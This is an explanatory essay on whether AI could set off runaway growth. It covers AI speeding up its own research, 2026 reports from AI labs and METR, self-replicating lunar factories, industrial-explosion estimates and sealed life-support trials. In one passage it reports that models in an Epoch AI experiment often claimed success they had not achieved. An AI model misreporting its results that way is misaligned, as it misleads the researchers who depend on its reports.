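Growth accelerates when each doubling of output raises the number of researchers by more than it raises the difficulty of finding new ideas. In the first row, machine researchers turn steady growth into hyperbolic growth, with infinitely many doublings in 40 years. In the second row, they keep growth steady, and in the third, they only delay its decline. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that Good's intelligence explosion would not follow if ideas became too much harder to find or if the feedback loop met a bottleneck.

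Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the difficulty in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Keeping the density of computer chips doubling on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Density doubled more than twenty times in that period, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more effort than the last, which is close to the table's first row. For the American economy as a whole, they estimate that each doubling of productivity has taken more than eight times the effort of the one before, which is far beyond the table's last row. If that figure holds, machines that replaced only researchers would not produce runaway growth in the wider economy.

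Advocates argue that growth could accelerate even if new ideas become harder to find. If machines could do ordinary work as well as research, the economy could use its output to build its entire workforce. Suppose that a set of machines earns enough in ten years to pay for a second set. Output then doubles every ten years without any new ideas, and every invention that makes the machines more productive shortens that time. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions for such explosive growth in 2017. Machines would have to replace people in nearly every kind of work, and supplies of land, energy and materials would have to keep pace.

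The speed of growth also depends on how soon each improvement takes effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research as a loop with three quantities: how much improvements in AI raise research productivity, how quickly further progress becomes harder, and how long an improvement takes to make research more productive. In the first row of the table, a five-year wait before each new set of machines started work would lengthen the second, third and fourth doublings from 10, 5 and 2.5 years to 12.5, 7.5 and 5 years. Growth would still accelerate, but people would have more time to adapt.

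### Tasks that do not speed up

Suppose a new battery takes ten years to develop, with nine years spent on reading, design and calculation, and one on building cells and charging them until they wear out. If machines learned to do the nine years of work instantly, development would be ten times as fast, and no further improvement in their reasoning could speed it up. If they did that work only ten times as fast, development would take 1.9 years, about a fivefold speed-up.

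When a share *p* of the work becomes instant, the whole can speed up by at most 1/(1 − *p*), which is tenfold at 90 per cent and a hundredfold at 99 per cent. The speed-up is unlimited only at 100 per cent. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it to processors in 1967. It helps to show where the difference in kind that advocates of the singularity claim would arise. If machines do 99 per cent of research, growth is still limited by the people who do the rest. The number of people stops mattering only when machines do everything, so the last small increase in automation matters more than all the automation before it.

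By Bloom and his colleagues' estimates for the American economy, even a permanent tenfold increase in research effort would not produce a singularity. It would eventually make productivity about twice as high as it would otherwise have been, which is a very large gain, but growth would then return to its old rate.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call tasks that lag behind "weak links" because they limit total output. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* models machines gradually automating both production and research, with parameters set to match American history. In the model, growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040, and 19 per cent higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. Someone who expects a singularity could reasonably object that the model takes its pace of automation from a past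 in which no machine could do research, but they would need evidence that the pace will be faster.

AI research is the field where machines are most likely to speed up invention, because much of the work is programming. But Cunningham and colleagues list other inputs that might fall behind, including human judgement, data and several uses of computing power. They cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and nearly all the rest on experiments. More capable AI might choose better experiments, but it would still need computing power to run them. They also describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of a system that are easy to test and then stalls on the others. The possible gains are also limited, since software that already runs at half its theoretical maximum efficiency can be made at most twice as efficient.

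According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's AI model Claude writes so much code that human review has already become the bottleneck. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law. But a company short of reviewers has good reason to build machines that review code, so review may no longer limit the loop next year.

### Whether cheap thinking would change the economy

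Even a successful loop inside AI companies might leave most of the economy unaffected. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, explained why using the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which people buy more when the price falls by 1 per cent.

If the elasticity is above one, spending on computation rises as computation gets cheaper, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy. For instance, if the price falls to a tenth and the elasticity is 1.2, people buy about 16 times as much and spend nearly 60 per cent more. If the elasticity is 0.8, they buy only about six times as much and spend over a third less. Computing would then become almost free and almost irrelevant to growth, like table salt. The economy carries on as before only if the elasticity is very close to one, which is why Quiggin called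 the situation a knife-edge. He thought the true figure was slightly above one, but suggested it might stay close to one because many problems may resemble weather forecasting, in which steady improvement takes exponentially more computation.

Quiggin reposted a related essay from 2005 under the same title on 29 November 2026. He judged that most of it applied to the current AI boom. In his view, superintelligent agents would take over the economy if anyone built them. Otherwise, a few fields such as coding and mathematics would change radically and others would barely change. He found the second outcome slightly more plausible but said nobody could tell for sure (Quiggin 2026).

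The economist William Nordhaus tested a similar idea in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (first issued in 2015). In his model, growth explodes only if information technology can replace other inputs easily enough. If that were happening, productivity growth should be speeding up, and more of national income should be going to the owners of capital, especially capital such as computers and software. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share was rising, but so slowly that it would need about a century to reach the level his model requires.

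His data came from before the recent advances in AI, so the tests are worth repeating. Early signs are still weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

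The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow adoption of those products by organisations. American factories took about forty years to make full use of electric motors, and the largest gains came after owners redesigned their buildings and workflows. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades for similar reasons. They predict that people will spend more of their working time supervising AI, and that organisations will be slow to trust it where mistakes are dangerous. They also reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines are about to leave people behind, because people have always extended their own abilities with tools.

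This describes very well how hospitals and factories are likely to adopt AI. It applies less well to an AI company, which can adopt its own tools the day it makes them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI, from broad abilities, which raise output elsewhere. The narrow abilities could accelerate while the economy hardly changed. Such an acceleration could replace the inventors of AI software without replacing the inventors of batteries, so it would pass the inventor test in only one field.

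### What AI companies reported in 2026

Most of the evidence that machines are taking over AI research comes from the companies that sell them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index with a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator. On Anthropic's busiest internal platform, about 30,000 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, were doing research or engineering at any one time.

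Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages. The company concedes that there is no standard method for measuring this and that having AI rate work done by AI carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index also measures shares of work rather than speed. Even if the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no human time, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Any larger gain has to come from the tasks that people and Claude share.

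In a risk report the month before, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the equivalent report from February and judged that its staff survey, which had 16 respondents, provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

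OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

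Two months later OpenAI published an update under the same main title, *Research acceleration*. It estimated that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded on their own in 79 per cent of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement might reflect changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents.

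### How strong the loop is

These figures show that AI does more of the work, but a self-sustaining acceleration requires each improvement to cause a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether this is happening in AI software. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests.

By one estimate, the efficiency of AI software and the research effort behind it have each been tripling every year, so a given percentage increase in effort yields about the same percentage increase in efficiency. Raising the index by one point takes roughly 15 per cent more efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if a one-point improvement makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop, the newer model alone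 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

They estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had improved by 16 points since Anthropic released its coding agent in early 2025, and a fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, each improvement leads to slightly more than half of another. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, the process is below critical mass, so the feedback would slightly more than double any initial gain and then fade out.

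Cunningham and colleagues stress that the estimate is rough. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a smaller figure would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average, and they expect the effect to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would average 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. No company publishes the figures needed to tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

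METR spent 11 weeks on an outside assessment of Anthropic that drew on confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. It found that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. This fits Anthropic's statement that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain. If that figure is right, AI's help alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

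This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. It does not establish a runaway, because development could speed up and then hold steady at the faster pace. METR found no conclusive evidence of an obstacle that would slow progress over the following year, but judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training by itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of published methods, likewise concluded that some systems can improve the way they improve in limited settings, but that nobody has shown this to accelerate reliably. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

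### Who has the ideas

The inventor test depends more on where the ideas come from than on the quantity of code. David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI reported one of the few independent experiments on this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). They gave recent models thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and asked them to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the published technique. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the published technique's gains, and the models were prone to claiming success anyway. One technique is a narrow basis for a verdict, but the experiment tests discovery more directly than a count of completed tasks does.

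OpenAI approached the same question in its November report by asking its researchers who had come up with each idea. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the main stage of training credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of them said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited all their ideas to people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

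Recollections of who contributed what are weak evidence, and people tend to remember their own part in a conversation best. Several OpenAI researchers complained that agents lack "research taste", the judgement to tell which problems and results are worth pursuing, but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. The agents they describe are more like a junior colleague than a printing press or a table of logarithms, but they do not yet replace the inventor. The highest level on Anthropic's scale is for AI that finds the problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys the solution without human involvement. The company says that none of its measured research has reached that level.

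## Self-sufficiency and machines that reproduce themselves

Machines that did all the world's inventing would still depend on people for copper, chips, electricity and repairs. Some advocates of the singularity expect this dependence to end too, so that whoever owned the machines would need nobody else. Self-sufficiency is the ability of a group or system to maintain and reproduce itself without imports. It is seldom complete, so engineers speak of a system's closure, the share of its parts, materials, energy and know-how that it can supply itself.

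A factory's degree of closure depends on what is measured. Suppose that a factory builds mining robots that each weigh 1,000 kilograms and contain 200 kinds of part. It makes 50 kinds of heavy part, weighing 960 kilograms in total, and imports 150 kinds of chip, sensor and bearing, weighing 40 kilograms. Its closure is 96 per cent by mass but 25 per cent by kinds of part. The factory might also generate all its own electricity, giving it full closure of energy, and still stop within a day if engineers elsewhere no longer sent it instructions. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on a NASA study of a factory on the Moon, pointed out that even a system able to make every part must also make enough of each, and make it fast enough.

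### Self-sufficient for whom

Almost no one has ever been self-sufficient. Even Robinson Crusoe relied on tools, guns and gunpowder that he took from a wrecked ship.

Small communities have come closer to self-sufficiency. A foraging band could make almost everything it used from what it found in its territory, though bands also exchanged stone, shells and marriage partners. A peasant household in medieval Europe grew most of its own food, often spun its own cloth, and bought salt and iron. Much of its equipment also reproduced itself, since each harvest supplied seed for the next and cows bore the calves that became the next plough team. A farmer with a tractor grows far more grain, but tractors do not reproduce themselves.

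Modern states have found independence harder. North Korea made self-reliance its official doctrine, but its farms depended on cheap oil and other supplies from the Soviet Union. When those supplies ended in the early 1990s, fertiliser production and harvests fell, and the famine that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps many more.

Advocates of the singularity imagine a closed economy of mines, power stations, factories and robots that needs no human workers. Its owners would depend entirely on the machines instead of on other people. If the machines failed, the owners would be worse off than peasants, who knew how to farm.

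### Dependence on strangers

In 1958 Leonard Read, an American campaigner for free markets, published "I, Pencil", an essay narrated by a pencil. Its wood was cedar from California and Oregon, its graphite came from Ceylon, and its eraser contained a rubbery substance made with rapeseed oil from the Dutch East Indies. The loggers needed saws, ropes and coffee, each with its own supply chain. Read concluded that no single person on Earth knew how to make a pencil.

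An advanced computer chip depends on far more people. A company in California may design it and send the design to a factory in Taiwan. The factory prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine has about 100,000 parts, including mirrors from one specialist German firm and a laser from another.

Industrialisation made people richer but also far more dependent on strangers. A system that could make computer chips without relying on strangers would reverse that trend, which is the best reason to count self-sufficiency as a difference in kind. Present technology offers only partial self-sufficiency. A household with solar panels and a battery can disconnect from the grid, but it then depends on factories that may be thousands of miles away instead of on a local power company.

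### A machine that builds itself

In the 1940s von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Many people thought it impossible, arguing that a car factory makes cars but cars can't make a factory. There was also a logical objection that a machine would need a description of itself to copy itself. Since that description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

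*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the report of the NASA study, describes von Neumann's answer. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with its instructions on a memory tape. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one specified on the tape, and throws it back if it is not. Once it has found and joined all the parts, it has a copy of its own body with a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on. Because the machine follows the tape during construction and simply copies it afterwards, the tape never has to describe itself, and the regress does not start. Living cells use DNA in much the same way, though biologists did not work out its structure until 1953.

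Von Neumann wanted a proof that would satisfy a determined sceptic, so he followed Ulam's suggestion and replaced the sea of parts with an unlimited chequerboard. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of its four neighbours. He showed how to lay out a pattern, his universal constructor, that could build any pattern of a certain class, including itself, from a description. He left the work as unfinished notes when he died.

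The proof answers the logical objection but reveals little about engineering, because the imagined machine is simply given its parts. Von Neumann saw that the choice of parts could make the problem trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath's team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. A factory that assembles imported components is similar to that robot, and its closure measures how much of the work it does itself.

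### The lunar factory

NASA's study took place at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980. The team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon. Robots would melt the soil into basalt paving, dig a circular mine around the site and carry the soil to a chemical plant. The plant would extract the elements that other machines needed to make parts. A roof of solar cells would power the site, which would start about 120 metres across and grow outwards.

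Freitas and Zachary chose a seed of 100 tonnes partly because that was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried, and partly because some of the machinery would not work on a much smaller scale. They assumed that the seed could produce its own weight in new machinery every year. Their estimates of mass and power, which they called crude, were compatible with that rate, but they did not derive the rate.

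Output compounds when factories copy themselves. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle recount an earlier calculation about making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-tonne plant that never copied itself would need 6,000 years. If it instead spent a year setting up, and every factory then built one copy a year, there would be 512 factories after ten years. Freitas and Zachary expected even faster growth if the factories worked together, with one building a second in a year, two building a third in six months, and three building a fourth in four months. Output would then reach about a million tonnes a year after ten years and around 4 billion after 18, which they took to be roughly the whole industrial output of humanity.

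These calculations assume that the factory makes everything it needs. The closest evidence Freitas and Zachary could cite came from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves, which found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

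If a system's closure is *c*, imports make up 1 − *c* of everything it builds, so each imported tonne supports 1/(1 − *c*) tonnes of product.

| Closure by mass | Product per tonne imported | Imports needed for a million tonnes of product |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes |
| 96% | 25 tonnes | 40,000 tonnes |
| 99% | 100 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
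| 100% | No limit | None |

This is Amdahl's law, with imports in place of the tasks that do not speed up. Raising closure from 96 to 99.9 per cent lets each imported tonne support forty times as much output. If closure stays the same, imports must grow as fast as the system. At 96 per cent closure, a lunar industry producing 4 billion tonnes a year would need 160 million tonnes of vitamin parts from Earth every year.

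Rare materials are one reason closure is so hard to complete. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each tonne of new machinery. A factory designed around 18 elements, most of them common on the Moon, would need 45 tonnes. One that used the same 84 elements as American industry, in the same proportions, would need 2,984 tonnes. In either case, between 2 and 14 tonnes would supply over 90 per cent of the materials, and the rest of the soil would be needed only for the last tenth.

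Filling one gap also tends to open others. A factory that cannot make bearings needs a machine that grinds them, and the grinder has parts that the factory cannot make either. If the design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each kind requires, on average, 0.9 additional kinds, the full list comes to 1,000 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10,000 kinds. If the average is 0.99, the list grows to 100,000, and if it is 1 or more, the list never ends. The list is finite for the world economy, which already makes everything it uses. Freitas and Zachary noted that nobody knew how much smaller than that a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

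Chips are the extreme case because they weigh almost nothing but need some of the most elaborate equipment ever built. They hardly affect closure by mass, so a factory could make 99 per cent of its own mass and still be unable to make the chips that control all its other parts.

### Starting crude and improving

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, set out a plan, first published in 2013, that starts with low closure and raises it. Rockets would land about 8 tonnes of advanced equipment, including 3D printers and three humanoid robots controlled by people on Earth. This equipment could not copy itself, but it would make a cruder second generation, two and a half times as heavy, from poor alloys. Each later generation would make better materials and a larger share of its own electronics: 90 per cent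 in the third, 95 in the fourth, 99 in the fifth and all of them in the sixth. Metzger and colleagues compared this to taking the Moon from the machinery of the 1700s to that of the 2000s within a few decades. They thought it could go much faster than it had on Earth because engineers already had the knowledge.

In the slower scenario modelled by Metzger and colleagues, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots, which corresponds to an average closure of about 92 per cent. In a faster one, 41 tonnes grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. That is nearly 1,000 tonnes for every tonne landed, or an average closure of 99.9 per cent. They also modelled an industry that never made its own chips, and within a few decades the chips alone became too expensive to launch.

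Their model is a spreadsheet, and they called the assessment very rough. It assumes that each printer makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, but commercial printers managed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At the commercial rate, one generation of machines could take ten years to build the next. When they cut the availability of solar power from 70 to 40 per cent of the lunar month, growth fell by more than a factor of ten. They also left out the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) put the cost of developing the hardware and running a lunar outpost at less than 30 per cent of the combined civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station.

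Metzger and colleagues avoided the word "self-replicator" because nothing in an economy copies itself alone. A steelworks needs mines and power stations, just as an animal species depends on many other species. They therefore planned for specialised sites that would trade with one another, perhaps with a single laboratory making all the Moon's chips. If they are right, self-sufficiency would take a large network of sites. Kurzweil's table-top device that makes almost anything would need a different technology, such as machines that build with individual molecules.

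### How many people an advanced economy needs

Until now, most of the know-how in any economy has been in people's heads, so the number of people needed to hold it is a rough guide to how large a self-sufficient society must be.

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that maintaining present technology, without extending it, would take between 100 million and a billion people. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted his reasoning in *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). Stross thought that civil aviation alone might require half a million specialists. Even an occupation with only 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year to maintain its numbers, which requires teachers and some allowance for dropouts. His upper figure was roughly the population of the regions that then made up the industrial economy. Cowen considered living standards instead,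 and guessed that if the world had only a billion people, mostly from the rich countries, they would be about 15 per cent poorer than in the actual world.

In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, John Quiggin (2025) noted that the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made nearly everything a modern economy required in the second half of the twentieth century, apart from some raw materials, and that their population did not reach a billion until 1980. He also made an estimate from the United States, which he put at 400 million people, adding 200 million for the foreigners who supply its imports and the people who supply them. The American population is actually nearer 340 million, which would reduce his total from 600 million to about 540 million. These figures show how many people have been enough, but the minimum could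 be much lower.

Much smaller estimates usually rest on different assumptions. One reader replied to Quiggin that half a million to a million people could support an advanced civilisation with the right automation, but offered no calculation. In the 1980s the physicist Gerard O'Neill estimated that an orbiting colony would need more than 10,000 people to be economic, but he was counting workers who would make goods for sale, so the colony would not have been self-sufficient. The number of people needed to avoid inbreeding is lower still, but it doesn't account for the workers needed to make chips.

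A population that is too small may also lose skills it once had. Farrell (2010), in *The Tasmania Effect*, connected Stross's question to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's work on cultural evolution. In their account, pupils usually copy their teachers imperfectly, and a large population makes up for this because it has more exceptional pupils. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 10,000 years ago, and its people later stopped making bone tools. Farrell cautioned that the theory seemed to rest more on modelling than on evidence. Archaeologists disagree about whether the Tasmanians lost skills or gave up tools they no longer needed.

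Machines could affect this kind of closure sooner than any other. If software could do the work of Stross's 500 experts, nobody would have to train 20 successors a year, and every copy of the software would retain all of the experts' knowledge. A tiny society could then have the know-how of a billion people, though it would still need the mines, refineries and chip factories.

### The industrial explosion

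In their 2025 essay "The Industrial Explosion", Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, described a feedback loop in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. They estimated that fully automated factories using existing physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill described three phases: AI directs human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturers build with atomic precision. They also discussed the case for an economy that doubles every week, which would need techniques nobody yet has.

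Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimated the speed of the loop in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that AI can do all the work that people can do, at a competitive price, and that it can control robots as well as it does office work. He uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and applies a method devised by von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. He estimates that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

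Countries do not reinvest on that scale now. They consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because they have little reason to build more factories than their workers can run. A machine economy could also build more workers. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour. It saves about $5,000 a week, so it pays for itself in about six weeks.

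Hanson reached a faster estimate with a simpler argument in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. Factories can usually produce equipment equal to their own value within a few weeks or months, so he thought that an economy with machines in place of nearly all its workers might double every month or so. The difference between a month and a year may be largely due to how many of its own inputs the system has to make. A factory that buys its steel, chips and electricity can match its own value quickly, whereas Binder's method also has to include the steelworks and power stations.

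Binder's result is a maximum rate, and it depends on the assumption about AI. He wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to the assumed level. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Binder's work showed an industrial explosion to be possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. Readers of *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a more technical version of the estimate, questioned whether four hours of battery storage would be enough for a solar-powered economy. Binder accepts that cheap oil would run out after a few doublings, and that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

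He also answers the objection that some tasks will resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is again 1/(1 − *c*), with *c* at 95 per cent. The argument works if most people can learn the remaining task. If that task is polishing lithography mirrors, retrained drivers will not help much for some years. Input-output tables are also a poor guide to such gaps because they measure dollar values, and a cheap part can be indispensable.

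### Robots that build robots

Robots have helped to build robots for more than forty years. In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a factory near Mount Fuji where robots would make other robots, with about 100 people supervising. This did not lead to explosive growth, because robots did only some of the work inside the factory and people did most of the work of supplying it.

Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months, but buyers mostly wanted the robots for research or marketing because the robots could do little useful work. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* found that even the most successful companies had deployed only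 a handful of humanoids in controlled trials. The American company Figure announced in 2025 that it planned to use its own humanoids to help build others.

Production is limited by the supply of precision reducers, sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Factories worldwide make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière expect this limit to rise. They judged that if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Binder expects tens of millions of robots of all kinds within a few years of AI reaching human level. His forecast includes robots building robots, which Denain and Rivière mostly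 left out.

The nearest historical precedent is wartime production. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 2.8 a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. Car factories switched to making weapons, however, and the economy as a whole grew by less than a fifth in every year of the war. Output of one product can grow very fast by drawing workers and materials from the rest of the economy. An industrial explosion would require mines, power stations and machine-tool makers to grow at that rate too.

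In *Toward deep automation*, Drexler calls the usual picture of humanoids building humanoids "neither credible nor realistic" because such robots are costly (one robotic hand costs €110,000), clumsy and slow. He thinks advanced manufacturing suits machines that repeat simple motions millions of times. This objection applies more to the humanoid companies than to Binder, who does not expect his robots to look like people and thinks manufacturers would redesign production around the robots.

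Economists could detect progress towards a closed machine economy by measuring how much of an industry's value goes to owners of capital instead of workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes an indicator that measures this share across every stage of the industry's supply chain. If the share reached 100 per cent, the industry would be running without human labour from the mine to the finished product.

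Binder expects the political effects to be as large as the economic ones. Governments have always needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Rulers who live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and often ignore them. But an oil state still needs foreign customers, engineers and weapons, whereas a state with a closed machine economy would need none of these. On present evidence, that independence would require a national-scale industrial system, so only a government or a very large company could hope to achieve it.

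## Living away from Earth

A state with a closed machine economy could do without foreign suppliers, but its people would still depend on Earth for air, soil and the gravity their bodies evolved in. Some advocates of the singularity expect people to escape that dependence as well. Living away from Earth can mean four things, two of which people have already done.

| Meaning | What it requires | Furthest anyone has got |
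|---|---|---|
| Visiting | Transport both ways and supplies for the trip | Twelve Apollo astronauts walked on the Moon and stayed about three days at most |
| An outpost supplied from Earth | Regular cargo, spare parts and replacement crews | Crews have occupied the International Space Station since November 2000 |
| A settlement that survives if supply stops | Life support that recycles nearly everything, industry that can replace its own equipment, and children who grow up healthy | Nobody has tried |
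| Expansion by machines without people | Industry that can copy itself, but no air, food or children | Robots explore Mars but cannot make their own spare parts |

The hard step for people is going from an outpost to a settlement. An essay in The Space Review describes an outpost as joined to Earth by a "fragile umbilical cord" and argues that only settlements that can sustain themselves and grow would protect the species from a disaster on Earth. Elon Musk has long used a similar test, which is whether a city on Mars would die out if ships from Earth stopped coming for any reason.

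### Sealed rooms and gardens

In September 1991 eight people began a two-year stay in Biosphere 2, a sealed glass and steel building in the Arizona desert with a farm, a small rainforest and a miniature ocean. Within 16 months the oxygen in their air fell from 20.9 per cent to about 14.5, equivalent to an altitude of roughly 4,000 metres, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants should have turned that carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but much of it reacted with the building's bare concrete instead. The crew grew most of their food and lost a good deal of weight. Most of the vertebrate species died out, as did the pollinating insects.

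Biosphere 2's small size made the problem worse. It held about five tonnes of oxygen for each member of its crew, whereas the Earth's atmosphere holds about 150,000 tonnes for every person alive, enough that a local imbalance does no harm.

Engineers have done better with water. NASA announced in 2023 that the International Space Station was recovering 98 per cent of its crew's water, including urine, sweat and breath, up from about 93 per cent. An astronaut who uses 3.8 litres a day now needs about 28 litres of new water a year, down from 97. Food is a much larger burden because almost all of it comes from Earth. With packaging, it weighs about 1.8 kilograms per person per day, or some 660 kilograms a year.

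The longest trial of a system that grows its own food took place at Beihang University in Beijing, in a sealed facility called Lunar Palace 1. Two teams of four volunteers took turns living inside for 370 days in 2017 and 2018, with one stay lasting 200 days. They grew crops under lamps and recycled their water, air and waste. The designers reported that the system regenerated 98.2 per cent of the materials that kept the crew alive, so each tonne of imports would support about 55 tonnes of consumption.

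That figure leaves out the lamps, the pumps and the building, and the electricity came from the city outside. If a farm under lamps turned 2 per cent of its electricity into food energy, a person eating 2,500 kilocalories (2.9 kilowatt-hours) a day would need about 145 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day for meals alone. That is roughly five times what an average American home uses. On most of the Moon the farm would also need power through nights that last two weeks.

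Lunar Palace suggests that a few people could live for years on very little imported food. It is weaker evidence that they could do so for a lifetime, because slow faults like the one in Biosphere 2's concrete may take longer than a year to appear.

### Radiation, gravity and children

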